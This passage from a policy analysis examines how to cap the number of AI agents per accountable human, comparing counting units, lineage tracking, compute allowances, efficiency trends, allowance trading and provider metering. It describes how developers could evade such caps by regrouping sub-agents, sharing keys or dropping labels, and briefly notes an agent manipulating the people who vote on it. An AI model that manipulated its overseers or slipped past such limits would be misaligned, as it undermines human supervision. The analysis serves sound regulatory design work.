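| Agents running at once | The highest number at any moment | 2 + 20 = 22 | Fail | Fail |
| Agents ever created | Every agent that ran during the hour | 2 + 100 = 102 | Fail | Fail |
| Agent-hours | The running time of all agents | 2 + (100 × 0.1) = 12 | Fail | Pass |
| Credentials | Keys or tokens that prove an agent's authority | 2 if sub-agents use their root's key, 102 if each has its own | Pass or fail | Pass or fail |

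The same hour of work can therefore count as anything from 2 to 102, depending on the unit. Some of the units also need a time period. At this pace an eight-hour day would create about 800 agents, so a cap of 20 on agents ever created means little until the law specifies a period, such as an hour or a day. A cap of 10 agent-hours per hour limits the average number of agents running at once to ten.

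Root agents are the easiest to count, but their number is also the easiest to lower. The person could start a single agent and tell it to start the other two. The number of roots would fall from two to one, while every other count stayed the same or rose slightly. Ordinary product design can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* lists four ways to divide work in Claude Code, one of which is to have a single session start several sub-agents. Someone who instead opened ten independent sessions would have ten roots, though the work might be identical.

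The developer can lower the number of agents running at once by spreading the work out. In the example, the sub-agents are busy for only 30 minutes of the hour. If each root split every batch of ten into two groups of five, a batch would take 12 minutes instead of six, and five batches would fill the hour exactly. The peak would fall from 22 to 12 without delaying the final result. Very brief agents are also hard to count, because an inspector who looked once a minute would miss most of those that exist for 20 milliseconds.

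A developer can lower the number of agents ever created by reusing sub-agents. Ten sub-agents, five for each of the two root agents, could work for the whole hour and complete ten tasks each. The person would then have created 12 agents instead of 102. If the developer clears a sub-agent's memory between tasks, the law would have to decide whether it is still the same agent. If the law treats clearing the memory as the end of the agent, the developer can avoid this by leaving one sentence in the memory.

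Agent-hours are harder to reduce by this kind of regrouping, because a hundred six-minute tasks take ten hours of running time however the developer divides them. Faster chips would reduce the count, though. If the sub-agents ran twice as fast, those ten hours would become five and the total would fall from 12 to 7, which is under the stricter cap. Lawmakers must also decide whether to count the time an agent spends waiting. According to Anthropic, Claude Code agents that reach the account's usage limit can pause until it resets. Counting waiting time would add those hours to the total even though the agents did no work.

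Credentials are the least reliable unit for counting agents. It is physically possible for 102 agents to use one key, although a registry could forbid it. Without such a rule, a cap on credentials would encourage developers to have agents share keys, which would make harmful acts harder to trace.

A developer can go further and replace the two root agents with a script, an ordinary program that follows fixed steps. Anthropic already offers this commercially in what it calls dynamic workflows, where Claude writes a script for the task, and the script then starts the sub-agents, keeps their results and determines what runs next. The script has no planning loop of its own, so it would not be an agent under Reid and colleagues' definition. If the roots only handed out tasks and collected answers, a script and ten reused sub-agents could finish the same hundred tasks in the same hour. The peak,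 the number created and the agent-hours would each be ten, so the person would satisfy the stricter cap on all three measures without losing any output. The number of root agents would be either zero or ten, depending on whether the law regards the script or the person as having started the sub-agents.

Of the five units, agent-hours come closest to measuring the total work that a cap on owners' power would have to limit. A rule could instead measure compute, which would avoid having to decide where one agent ends and another begins.

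### How large the trees have become

Current products create far larger trees than the one in the example. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offers subscribers a swarm in which a main agent decides how to divide a job and how many sub-agents to start. The version released in January 2026 could start up to 100 sub-agents, according to the company's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*. By April the maximum was 300, according to its *Agent Swarm*. When one user asked for the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube categories, the system started all 300.

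If each person could run at most ten agents at once, that search would need 31 accountable humans. A count of root agents would record only one agent. The main agent's own record would reveal little more. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes a main agent that oversees 15 steps while its sub-agents carry out up to 4,000.

Moonshot AI also reports that the swarm finishes tasks about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. If that figure is right, banning parallel sub-agents would make such a task take about 4.5 times as long, rather than 300 times. A limit on agents running at once may therefore slow users down much less than the size of the swarm suggests. The slowdown would be greater for work that splits cleanly into independent parts.

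The number of agents running at once can be far smaller than the total number created, as Anthropic's figures for one product show. *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* advertises "tens to hundreds of parallel subagents in a single session". The guide *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)* limits each run to 16 agents at once and 1,000 in total. At those limits, most of the agents would have to wait for others to finish. The limit on the total exists to stop a faulty program from creating agents without end, so engineers already cap the number of agents ever created, though for reasons unrelated to accountability.

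A longer project widens the gap between the number of agents running at once and the number ever created. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe an experiment in which 16 parallel Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The project took two weeks and about 2,000 sessions, and cost less than $20,000. If each session counts as an agent, the project would have needed two accountable humans under a cap of ten agents per human running at once, and about 200 under a cap of ten ever created per human. If all 16 agents had worked without a break for the two weeks, they would have used 5,376 agent-hours.

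### Recording each agent under its parent

Lineage tracking registers every sub-agent under the agent that started it, so the record forms a tree that leads back to a person. A regulator using it doesn't have to decide where each agent begins. A sub-agent may have only permissions that its parent has, and whatever it uses counts against its parent's allowance.

Limiting permissions is not enough on its own. If an agent that may spend $100 starts ten sub-agents and each inherits the same permission, together they can spend $1,000. The allowance has to be something that the parent divides. Write a(p) for the allowance of an agent p, u(p) for what it uses itself, and a(c₁) to a(cₙ) for what it gives to its n sub-agents. The rule is then

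u(p) + a(c₁) + a(c₂) + … + a(cₙ) ≤ a(p).

If every agent in the tree obeys this rule, the whole tree cannot use more than the root received, whatever its shape. In the worked example, each root could receive six agent-hours, use one itself and give 0.1 agent-hours (six minutes) to each of its 50 sub-agents. A sub-agent could start two more, but they would have to share its six minutes, so the developer would gain no extra agent-hours by splitting agents or adding layers.

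Claude Code already has parts of this system. Anthropic states that the built-in sub-agents inherit the permission rules of the conversation that started them, and that all sub-agents draw on the same usage limits. Sub-agents can start other sub-agents only to a certain depth. But the usage limits apply to each account, so someone with two accounts would have two allowances.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal version of lineage tracking. Its Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each AI system and link it to a legal person. Before every significant act, a software check would compare the act with the agent's written mandate. The check could allow the act, deny it, forward it or escalate it to the responsible person.

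They start from the human span of control, a management term for the number of subordinates one person can direct. In their view, the speed of AI agents already strains accountability when one human oversees one agent, and does so acutely when one human answers for many. Under AULA, the responsible person would make decisions in advance, as an investor does when setting the prices at which a broker should buy and sell shares. The person would then have "one line to the orchestrator", the agent that directs the rest, and the sub-agents' credentials would carry the orchestrator's limits down the tree.

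AULA uses "replicant" for both a copy of an agent and a sub-agent with a different job, and "collection" for an agent together with its replicants. Before an agent could create a replicant, the system would check a replication policy that states how many replicants it may create, to what depth, for what purpose and on which machines. The new agent would receive its own entry under its creator's, a credential that expires, and limits on its permissions and spending. The policy could also set limits for the whole collection, which would prevent spending limits from multiplying as described above. Withdrawing an agent's authority would invalidate the credentials of every agent below it.

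A legislator could add a per-human cap to this framework, since the law would set minimum registration requirements and each firm would write its own replication policy on top of them. No firm's policy could exceed the cap. AULA also accepts companies as the responsible party, so the law would have to require a named human at the top of each tree.

Yet the paper's argument also counts against a low cap. If a person can govern a collection of agents through rules she approved beforehand, the number of agents below the orchestrator matters less. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that written rules leave gaps. An agent that runs an online shop could stay within its spending limit, deal only with approved parties, and still mislead customers with its prices. When the rules do not settle a case, the agent must ask, and a growing collection could raise questions faster than anyone can answer them.

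AULA therefore limits how often the whole collection can escalate questions to the person. When questions arrive faster than the limit allows, the system narrows what the agents may do or suspends further replication until the person has caught up. An agent may not approve a question from a replicant that it created. This amounts to a cap on agents that adjusts to their overseer's available attention, which in principle would work better than a fixed number. But the firm also writes the rules about when an agent must ask, so a firm that wanted a larger collection could loosen them to make its agents ask less often. Blycha and colleagues plan simulations to compare combinations of these controls, but there is no evidence yet about how well they would work.

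Registration also takes time. Arbel and colleagues estimate that checking a credential against a registry would take 100 to 300 milliseconds. For an agent whose task takes 20 milliseconds, the check would last at least five times as long as the task. The firm's own system would probably have to record such agents and report the totals later, so the count would depend on the firm's honesty.

Neither system could register an agent whose operator avoids registration. Under AULA, banks, airlines and other participating organisations would refuse to deal with an unregistered replicant, which would limit what it could obtain. Blycha and colleagues concede that the design would not stop someone from copying a freely available model onto hardware outside the system.

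### Sub-agents from another firm

Tracing which agent created which is simple when one firm starts them all. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks whether an AI agent may delegate work to other agents, and who should be liable when harm occurs. Under the common law, human agents may not delegate their authority without the principal's express or implied consent. Blycha and colleagues point out that this rule does not cover AI systems, which are not agents in the legal sense, but they think its rationale may apply even more strongly to AI systems. An AI can appoint sub-agents faster than any principal could review them.

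Suppose the law allows ten agents running at once per accountable human, so a publisher with two such humans can run 20. It runs 15, one of which hires a translation company whose system puts 30 more agents on the job. If hired agents count towards the customer's total, the publisher has 45 and breaks the law, perhaps without knowing how the translator organises its work. If they count towards the supplier's total, the publisher stays at 15 and the translator needs three accountable humans. Counting them towards both totals would record 75 agents when only 45 are running, and would penalise firms for buying services they could have performed themselves.

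Counting agents under the supplier is the better default, because the supplier can stop them. The customer can cancel the order and withdraw any authority it granted, but the software may keep running. In the home-network story, the householder's count would include the seventeen Claudes, and also the Qwens if the householder's own agent started them. The GPT-7 service and MeshBoost would each count their own agents. If the customer rents agents and directs them itself, the customer should count them, because it can then stop them.

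Counting hired agents toward the supplier's total works only if the supplier is subject to the cap. Reid and colleagues distinguish between agents under one organisation, agents of several organisations under agreed rules, and agents in open environments with no central authority. Under agreed rules, the translator can report its 30 agents to a registry that the publisher also uses. In an open environment, the translator may be anonymous or abroad, and the publisher may be the only party a regulator can reach. The law could then add the hired agents to the customer's total unless the supplier proves that it has registered them. This would give the customer a reason to choose registered suppliers, but a customer that hired an unregistered one would have to rely on it to report how many agents it used.

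Some agents will work for several customers in the same hour. Agent-hours are easier to divide between firms than any count of agents, because a firm cannot sensibly report a third of an agent created but can report that an agent spent 40 minutes on one customer's work and 20 on another's.

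## Using computing power as the counted unit

A rule that counts computing operations doesn't need to define what counts as one agent. If ten sub-agents share a job, the inspector needs only their total operations. Regrouping the sub-agents or replacing the root agent with a script hardly changes that total. Faster chips don't change it either, and an agent that is waiting adds nothing to it. Splitting a job usually adds some calculation, because each sub-agent must read its own instructions and some shared material, so a compute cap slightly favours smaller trees of agents.

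### What a daily allowance buys

Running a language model takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter. The guide *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives this estimate and a figure of 6 FLOP for training, which also requires calculating how to adjust each parameter. The estimate uses active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many blocks of parameters and use only a few of them for any one token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counts only the experts in use.

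Running a model with P active parameters on T tokens takes about 2 × P × T floating-point operations (FLOP). Suppose the law allows each accountable human 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, roughly what one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do in 17 minutes at full speed. If a person's agents run on a model with 10¹¹ (100 billion) active parameters, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The allowance then covers 5 million tokens a day, enough for ten agents that use 500,000 each.

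On a model with 10¹⁰ active parameters, a tenth the size, the same allowance is enough for 50 million tokens, or a hundred such agents. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, likewise estimate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable current models, or billions on cheaper ones. A cap meant to limit the total work agents do can let users choose between a few strong agents and many weak ones, but a cap meant to keep agents under human supervision can't, because a hundred weak agents probably need more watching than ten strong ones.

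The estimate leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the text before it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so the estimate is too low for agents with long histories. It can also be too high, because an agent's software sends much of the same text with every request. A provider that has stored the earlier results can skip most of the calculation, although the tokens still appear on the bill. Legislators would have to decide whether the law counts operations performed or an estimate based on tokens.

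### Operations do not measure danger

An agent can delete a company's customer records with a 20-token command. The larger model uses 4 × 10¹² FLOP to write that command, or 0.0004 per cent of the daily allowance. Translating an archive could use the whole allowance without producing any decision that a supervisor needs to review. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to limit compute, calls it "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk" in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks an AI system that is expert only in virology, for example, deserves more scrutiny than its general abilities would suggest.

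A compute cap also discourages safety checks, because they use the same allowance as other work. A firm has less computing power left if it runs a second model to monitor its agents, or if its agents check their work before acting. Exempting monitoring would remove this penalty, but it would give firms a reason to describe ordinary work as monitoring.

Counting operations also leaves some questions of definition open. People use AI chips for purposes that involve no agents, such as making videos, chatting and simulating the weather. A cap on all computing with these chips would restrict those uses too, while a cap only on agents' computing requires a test for whether a system is an agent. That test is still easier than counting agents, because the inspector has to classify the system but not divide it into units.

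### Why a fixed allowance loosens

As models improve, the same number of operations does more work. Estimates of how fast this happens differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

The largest figures are for price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam, cost about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

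Falling prices don't necessarily loosen a cap on operations, because prices also fall when chips get cheaper or competition reduces providers' margins. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to remove both effects. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year for the most cost-effective models between April 2024 and November 2025. They then looked only at open-weight models, where providers have little room for a markup because anyone can download and run them, and adjusted for the fall in hardware prices. The remaining decline was about threefold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. This is the best available estimate of running efficiency, the rate at which the calculation needed for a given task shrinks, but it is inferred from prices rather than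 from a count of operations.

Training efficiency concerns the compute needed to create a model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability and placed 179 models on it. To separate better methods from larger training runs, they measured how much capability rose with extra compute in three families of Llama models, in which Meta had used the same recipe at several sizes. They credited any improvement that extra compute could not explain to algorithms. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but estimates range from no improvement to 50-fold, depending mainly on which Llama family they use.

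Each rate loosens a different kind of cap:

| What falls | Central estimate per year | Over three years | Kind of cap it loosens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to run a model at a given score | 3× | 27× | Operations used to run agents |
| Compute to train a model of a given capability | 6× | 216× | Operations used in training |
| Price of a given score | 13× | About 2,200× | Spending on AI |

Under a fixed allowance of 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, the person in the example could therefore get the work of ten of today's agents this year and of 270 in three years. If the regulator tried to prevent this by dividing the allowance by 13 each year, it would be confusing the fall in price with the gain in running efficiency. After three years, the allowance would cover about an eighth of the work of one of today's agents.

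A fixed allowance supports more work over time mainly for tasks that models can already do. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best models became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the models grew and reasoned at greater length. Zhu (2026) reports in *The Price of Intelligence* that the buyer's price per completed task has stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell. Both studies measure prices, but using more tokens also requires more operations. For someone who always switches to the newest model, a fixed allowance might support fewer but more capable agents each year.

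A cap on chips rather than operations would also loosen because a chip's rated speed is a poor guide to how many agents it can run. Running a model often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch numbers from memory than on how fast it can calculate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its rated computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A limit on operations performed would have counted the extra work that a limit on rated capacity would have missed.

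### Ways to reset the cap

The law could cut the allowance by a fixed factor each year. Firms could plan for it, and nobody would have to measure efficiency gains. But the factor might be wrong, and the error would compound. If the law divides the allowance by three each year and running efficiency only doubles each year, a person can do 30 per cent of the original work after three years. If efficiency rises fivefold each year, she can do 4.6 times the original work. No single factor would suit every task either. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

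An index of capability would let the cap change as AI capabilities change. The obvious candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI reports that the index's frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026.

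However, the frontier can also rise because companies use more compute per answer, which does not increase what a fixed compute allowance can do. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half the measured progress on GPQA Diamond with higher spending on running the models. A regulator that cut the allowance whenever the frontier rose would therefore cut it too far. The right index would track how many operations a model needs to reach a fixed score, which providers would have to disclose.

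Such an index would still depend on which benchmarks went into it. When Zhu excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated fall in quality-adjusted prices changed by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Ho and colleagues add that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones effectively doubles its weight. Companies with money at stake would argue over these choices.

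A regulator's review could take account of things that no index covers, such as accidents or better monitoring. Under Aguirre's plan, an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that proved safe. But the limit in effect loosens every month the agency delays, because algorithms keep improving, and those who benefit have reason to prolong the review. If the limit tightened on a schedule unless the regulator changed it, they would have reason to speed the review up instead. The regulator could then use an index to decide when to investigate. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38 per cent of the cases with no acceleration. That rate is tolerable for starting an investigation but far too high for changing the limit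 automatically.

### A market in allowances

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, propose a complete system for rationing the compute that runs models. They want to reduce emissions and help small companies and academics compete; their design does not address accountability. Each year a governing body would give large AI companies free allowances for the electric power they use to serve customers. Training would be exempt because Bornstein and Bedi fear that capping it would damage research. A company could sell unused allowances or save them for later years, and would face a heavy penalty for using more power than its allowances covered.

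The allocation follows a formula from emissions trading:

A = O × B × C.

A is the company's allowance. O is its output, measured in FLOP, for which the body could use a two-year rolling average. B is a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and C is an assistance factor, normally 1, which the body can raise for clean energy or lower as a punishment for past violations. If the company itself needs E per FLOP, it can run

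F = A / E = O × C × (B / E).

A company that matches the benchmark can therefore do as much computing as before. A company that needs 20 per cent less power per FLOP than the benchmark can do 25 per cent more computing or sell its surplus allowances. One that needs 25 per cent more power per FLOP has to cut its computing by a fifth or buy allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten each year and so reduce the total number of operations, but the formula does not guarantee that the total will fall. If a company's efficiency improves in step with the benchmark, B / E stays at 1 and the company can run just as many operations. If its business grows, O rises too, and so do its later allocations. Bornstein and Bedi deliberately avoid a fixed total because they fear it would lead companies to turn users away or move abroad.

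Their main result concerns what a company would choose to do. They assume that its losses from poor performance shrink as it uses more FLOP, x, according to x^(−s), where s is a positive constant, and that each FLOP costs a. The company does best by using

x = (s/a)^(1/(s+1)).

If a company can buy and sell allowances at a price b per FLOP, each FLOP it uses also means selling fewer allowances or buying more, so the best amount to use falls to (s/(a+b))^(1/(s+1)). For example, with s = 1, a = 0.01 and b = 0.03, use drops from 10 units to 5. In the simulations, companies with large enough allocations end up better off than without the scheme, because they can sell the allowances they don't use.

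The theorem shows that companies use less of something when it costs more. Bornstein and Bedi choose the price b rather than derive it from supply and demand. If the governing body handed out more allowances than companies wanted, the price would fall towards zero and the reduction in use would disappear.

They also cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found ways to train and run strong models with far less compute while working under American restrictions on chip exports. They welcome this as proof that scarcity encourages efficiency. But the same effect could weaken a cap on agents, because a tight compute limit would give developers a stronger reason to find ways to run more agents on the same compute.

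### Hard limits on training and speed

Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities, which he believes nobody could control. He proposes capping the total compute behind any output of an AI model, including the compute used to train it, at 10²⁷ FLOP, and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Governments could adjust both limits. Developers would report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, a speed that takes roughly 1,000 H100 chips. Chips would need a regularly renewed licence to keep calculating, so a regulator could stop a system by withholding the renewal.

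Applying the limits requires deciding which computations count toward an output. The *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human use a causal graph that includes every computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. The count therefore includes the work of sub-agents and the training of a large model whose answers a developer used to train a smaller one. The running speed is the compute added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them.

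The count includes the computing power used for earlier AI outputs, going back to wherever a human significantly changed the input. This effectively limits how much computing can happen between two substantial human contributions, which is close to a limit per accountable human. It also gives firms a reason to have someone rewrite a paragraph at each stage to restart the count. Much would depend on what an inspector accepted as significant.

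In Aguirre's example of how the plan could start, the United States would first pause training runs above the limit and then require registration and licensing within about a year. It would negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips, and a new international agency would verify compliance. He considers this feasible because few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them. Besides limiting compute, he would impose strict liability on developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

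A fixed training limit would not restrict capabilities for long, because the computing power needed to train a given capability falls each year. Keep the Future Human acknowledges this and cites a 2.5-fold yearly improvement in image recognition. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that now takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train would take less than 5 × 10²⁴ in three years. A developer could then reach it without even passing the reporting threshold.

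### Allotting compute to people

Neither proposal depends on the number of accountable humans, but either could be changed to do so. In Bornstein and Bedi's formula, the legislator would replace past output with a fixed allowance multiplied by the number of humans, H. This would severely limit large companies. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI answers about 2.5 billion prompts a day at about 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP each, or 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. With a daily allowance of 10¹⁸ FLOP per human, OpenAI would need two million accountable humans. If the law instead counted the compute against the customers' allowances, each customer could send about 1,250 such prompts a day, and few would notice the limit. Counting compute against the customer also makes more sense for agents that the customer directs.

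The allowance should be measured in computing operations rather than electrical power. Under a power allowance, a person with efficient chips could run more agents than a neighbour with less efficient ones, even though she has no more time to supervise them.

Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second is much higher. On a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, it allows 500 million tokens per second, enough for ten million agents writing 50 tokens per second each. The limit also applies to each system separately, so a firm could run several unconnected systems just below it. A per-human limit would have to add the systems' speeds together.

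A per-human cap on speed is nevertheless useful. A daily total limits how much work a person's agents do, while a speed limit can also keep them from doing it faster than she can follow. Ten agents that each write 50 tokens per second would use up a daily allowance of 5 million tokens in under three hours. Spread evenly over 24 hours, the same allowance permits about 58 tokens per second. That is still several times faster than anyone reads, so a limit matched to human reading speed would have to be much lower.

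If the law multiplied Aguirre's limits by the number of accountable humans, a company could build a forbidden system by hiring more people. His limits would have to remain an absolute cap, regardless of how many personal allowances a company had.

### What trading would do

Emissions trading works because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it, so it makes sense for the companies that can cut emissions most cheaply to make the cuts. A limit meant to ensure supervision is different, because it matters who holds each allowance. Suppose 1,000 people each receive 10¹⁸ FLOP a day, and 999 of them sell their allowances to a company whose only accountable human is the thousandth. Total compute stays within the limit, but one person now answers for the compute of 1,000. The sellers don't help her supervise the agents that use their allowances, and they have no authority over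 those agents.

In Bornstein and Bedi's theorem, the amount of compute a company chooses depends on its costs and the market price, not on its allowance. If each accountable human brought a tradable allowance, appointing more of them would make the company richer without changing how much compute it wanted to use. The number of humans would determine who received the money from trading, but the ratio would no longer restrain anyone who could pay for more allowances.

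Letting people save unused allowances would cause a similar problem. Someone who used nothing for 29 days could run 300 agents on the thirtieth instead of ten, but she could not supervise more agents that day than on any other. A cap meant to protect supervision would need allowances that expire daily or even hourly.

The law could require the seller to remain accountable for the agents that use her allowance and to be able to stop them. The buyer would then be paying for her supervision as well as her compute, which is much the same as hiring her. Free trading is suitable if the rule is only meant to limit total energy or compute, but if the rule is meant to keep power dispersed, the richest buyers could defeat it by buying the allowances of everyone who needed cash.

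Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, try to keep money from buying authority over a single deployed agent. Verified people affected by the agent would contribute a special currency, separate from compute, to a fund for or against it. The system takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots on each side and squares each sum to get that side's weight. Five supporters who give 4 units each have a weight of (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 units has a weight of only 36, even though the supporters gave just 20 in total. If support exceeds opposition by enough, the agent's chips receive a signed licence for a limited amount of compute. The agent needs new approval when the licence expires, and no amount of support can raise its compute above a ceiling set by safety evaluators.

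The separate currency would fit a per-human cap, which also needs an authority that nobody can buy with spare compute. But the supporters approve the agent without becoming accountable for it, although the company that deploys it posts a bond against harm. The square-root formula also lets people gain weight by contributing through others. If the opponent gave his 36 units to nine people, who contributed 4 each on his behalf, their weight would be 324. Chandra and colleagues leave it to other systems to prevent such collusion, and regard an agent's ability to manipulate the people who vote on it as the main unsolved problem.

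## Measuring use through model providers, clouds and chips

A cap on tokens or operations requires measuring use, and model providers already count tokens for billing. They have also built many of the controls a cap would need, such as limits that block a customer's requests until the month ends. But providers built these systems to collect payment, control costs and protect their servers, so they measure use per account rather than per accountable human.

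### One request, from agent to meter

Suppose an engineer asks Claude Code to repair a program, and one of its sub-agents sends a file to the model. The software on her computer attaches a credential, often an API key, and short labels called headers to the request. Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide* lists headers that identify the session, the sub-agent that sent the request and, if another sub-agent started it, that parent sub-agent.

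Her firm may route the request through a gateway, a server it runs to pass requests on to providers. The gateway can record whose credential came with the request and then use the firm's own key to send it to the provider. It does not have to forward the session and sub-agent headers, so the provider may receive a request that identifies only the firm.

The provider links the key to an organisation and to one part of it, which Anthropic calls a workspace and OpenAI calls a project. The provider checks the limits, runs the model and counts the tokens the model reads and writes. According to Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API*, the organisation can look up its use by key, workspace and model in intervals as short as a minute, typically within five minutes of the request. OpenAI's *Usage* describes similar records, which customers can also group by user. But OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs*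 points out that if several applications share a key, the total may not show which of them sent a request.

None of these records shows how many agents were running. If 100 requests arrive in an hour, the totals look the same whether one agent took 100 steps or 100 agents took one step each. The provider could try to work out which requests came from the same agent by comparing their text, because an agent usually resends its history at each step. But sub-agents that start from the same instructions also send overlapping text, and the provider would have to examine the content of its customers' requests.

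A provider can count agents more directly when it hosts them itself. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets a limit of 300 requests a minute per organisation for creating agents, sessions and similar items on its Managed Agents service. At that rate, a customer could create 432,000 of these a day, far more than anyone could supervise.

For agents that run elsewhere, the provider depends on labels. Claude Code can send a random identifier for the user's prompt, and all sub-agents working on that prompt share it. A provider could combine this identifier with the session, agent and parent headers to reconstruct much of the tree of agents that came from one instruction. But the tree would not identify the person who gave the instruction, since Anthropic states that the agent header identifies an agent and not a person or a device.

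OpenAI's safety identifier comes closer to naming a person. It is a code that a developer can send with each request to represent the individual user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends making the code by hashing a username or email address, so that it does not directly show the original. The identifier is optional, and the user may not be the person accountable for the agents. A cap would need a compulsory label with the accountable human's registry number and a signature proving that she had accepted the agent.

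It would also need a common format. In *Grouping requests into conversations using an API gateway*, a user of the code editor Cursor asks for agent and parent headers and notes that three other coding tools already send similar headers, each with its own names. Software can translate between them. NVIDIA's *Session IDs* explains how Dynamo, a program for serving models, converts several tools' headers into one form.

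Ensuring that the labels are accurate is harder, because the customer's own software writes them. One setting in Claude Code turns off the prompt identifier, and a home-made agent need not send any labels. A provider could refuse requests without a signed label, but agents can share a label just as they can share a key. Sharing a label would defeat a cap on agents but not a cap on tokens, because all the tokens the agents used would count towards the same total. Providers' existing meters therefore suit a cap on compute much better than a cap on agents, and the only label providers would have to add is one for the human.

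### Alerts, rate limits and hard limits

With an alert, the customer learns that spending has reached some amount, but requests continue. A rate limit limits how fast the customer can use the service. A hard spending limit, once it is reached, blocks requests for the rest of the month.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* explains that alerts do not enforce a cap and that customers must switch on the hard limit separately. The distinction has caused confusion before. In May 2024, the software developer Simon Willison welcomed new project caps because OpenAI promised to reject requests above them (*OpenAI*, 2024). In the forum post *Project limits not being respected*, a customer reports that a test project with a $1 budget kept working after the dollar was spent, and that the only consequence was a warning email. A law requiring providers to apply a "limit" would have to state that requests above it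 must fail.

Rate limits are far too loose to serve as a personal allowance. The lowest standard limit Anthropic lists for Claude Fable 5.2 is 100,000 output tokens a minute, enough for 33 agents that each write 50 tokens per second. Over a day, it permits 144 million tokens, almost 29 times the allowance of 5 million in the earlier example. Input limits are looser than they look, because by default they don't count text the provider has stored from earlier requests. A customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80 per cent of them come from storage.

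Providers also raise their limits as customers buy more. Anthropic's standard monthly spending caps are $500, $1,000 and $200,000, depending on the customer's tier, and organisations with custom terms have none. OpenAI moves an organisation to a higher tier automatically once its total purchases pass a threshold. A per-human cap would have to let a firm raise its limit only by adding accountable humans, not by buying more.

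The way the limits nest is more useful. Write L for the organisation's limit, lᵢ for the limit of project i and uᵢ for what that project has used. The provider checks both conditions:

uᵢ ≤ lᵢ and u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ ≤ L.

The project limits may add up to more than the organisation's limit, because that limit still applies. A firm with four accountable humans could give each person a project for their agents, set each project's hard limit to that person's allowance, and set the organisation's limit to four times the allowance. The provider would then enforce a cap per human without knowing anything about the agents.

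The hard limits are in dollars, so they would allow more use as prices fell. The customer can also raise or remove the limits it has set. Anthropic states that a spending limit on an organisation's default workspace may miss some use, including sessions of its Managed Agents. To enforce a legal cap, the provider would have to set the limit in tokens or operations, apply it to every product and prevent the customer from changing it.

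OpenAI also notes that spending can go slightly over a hard limit because its systems take time to register that the customer has reached it. The excess is at most the customer's rate of use multiplied by the delay, so a rate limit helps to keep it small. At 100,000 tokens a minute, a one-minute delay would add 100,000 tokens, or 2 per cent of a 5-million-token allowance.

### Adding up one person's use

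A model provider cannot see how much a person uses other providers. OpenAI's usage dashboard does not combine totals even for a customer with several OpenAI organisations. Companies that pass requests on to many providers see more. One of them, OpenRouter, lets developers supply an identifier for each end user, but *User Tracking* states that OpenRouter sends providers only a hashed version. If a developer supplies no identifier, all of the developer's users share one identity at the provider. OpenRouter also cannot see requests sent directly to a provider.

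Someone therefore has to add up the totals. The providers would first convert tokens into operations, since a token takes more compute on a larger model. The three main designs for adding the totals differ in how quickly they detect excess use and how much they reveal.

A central register would hold each person's remaining allowance. Before running a person's agents, a provider would reserve part of that allowance, perhaps enough for 100,000 tokens at a time to avoid checking every request. This is the strictest design, because the register could reject a reservation. The register would also show which providers each person used, when and how much, which is a rough record of their working day. If the register failed, every agent that depended on it would stop.

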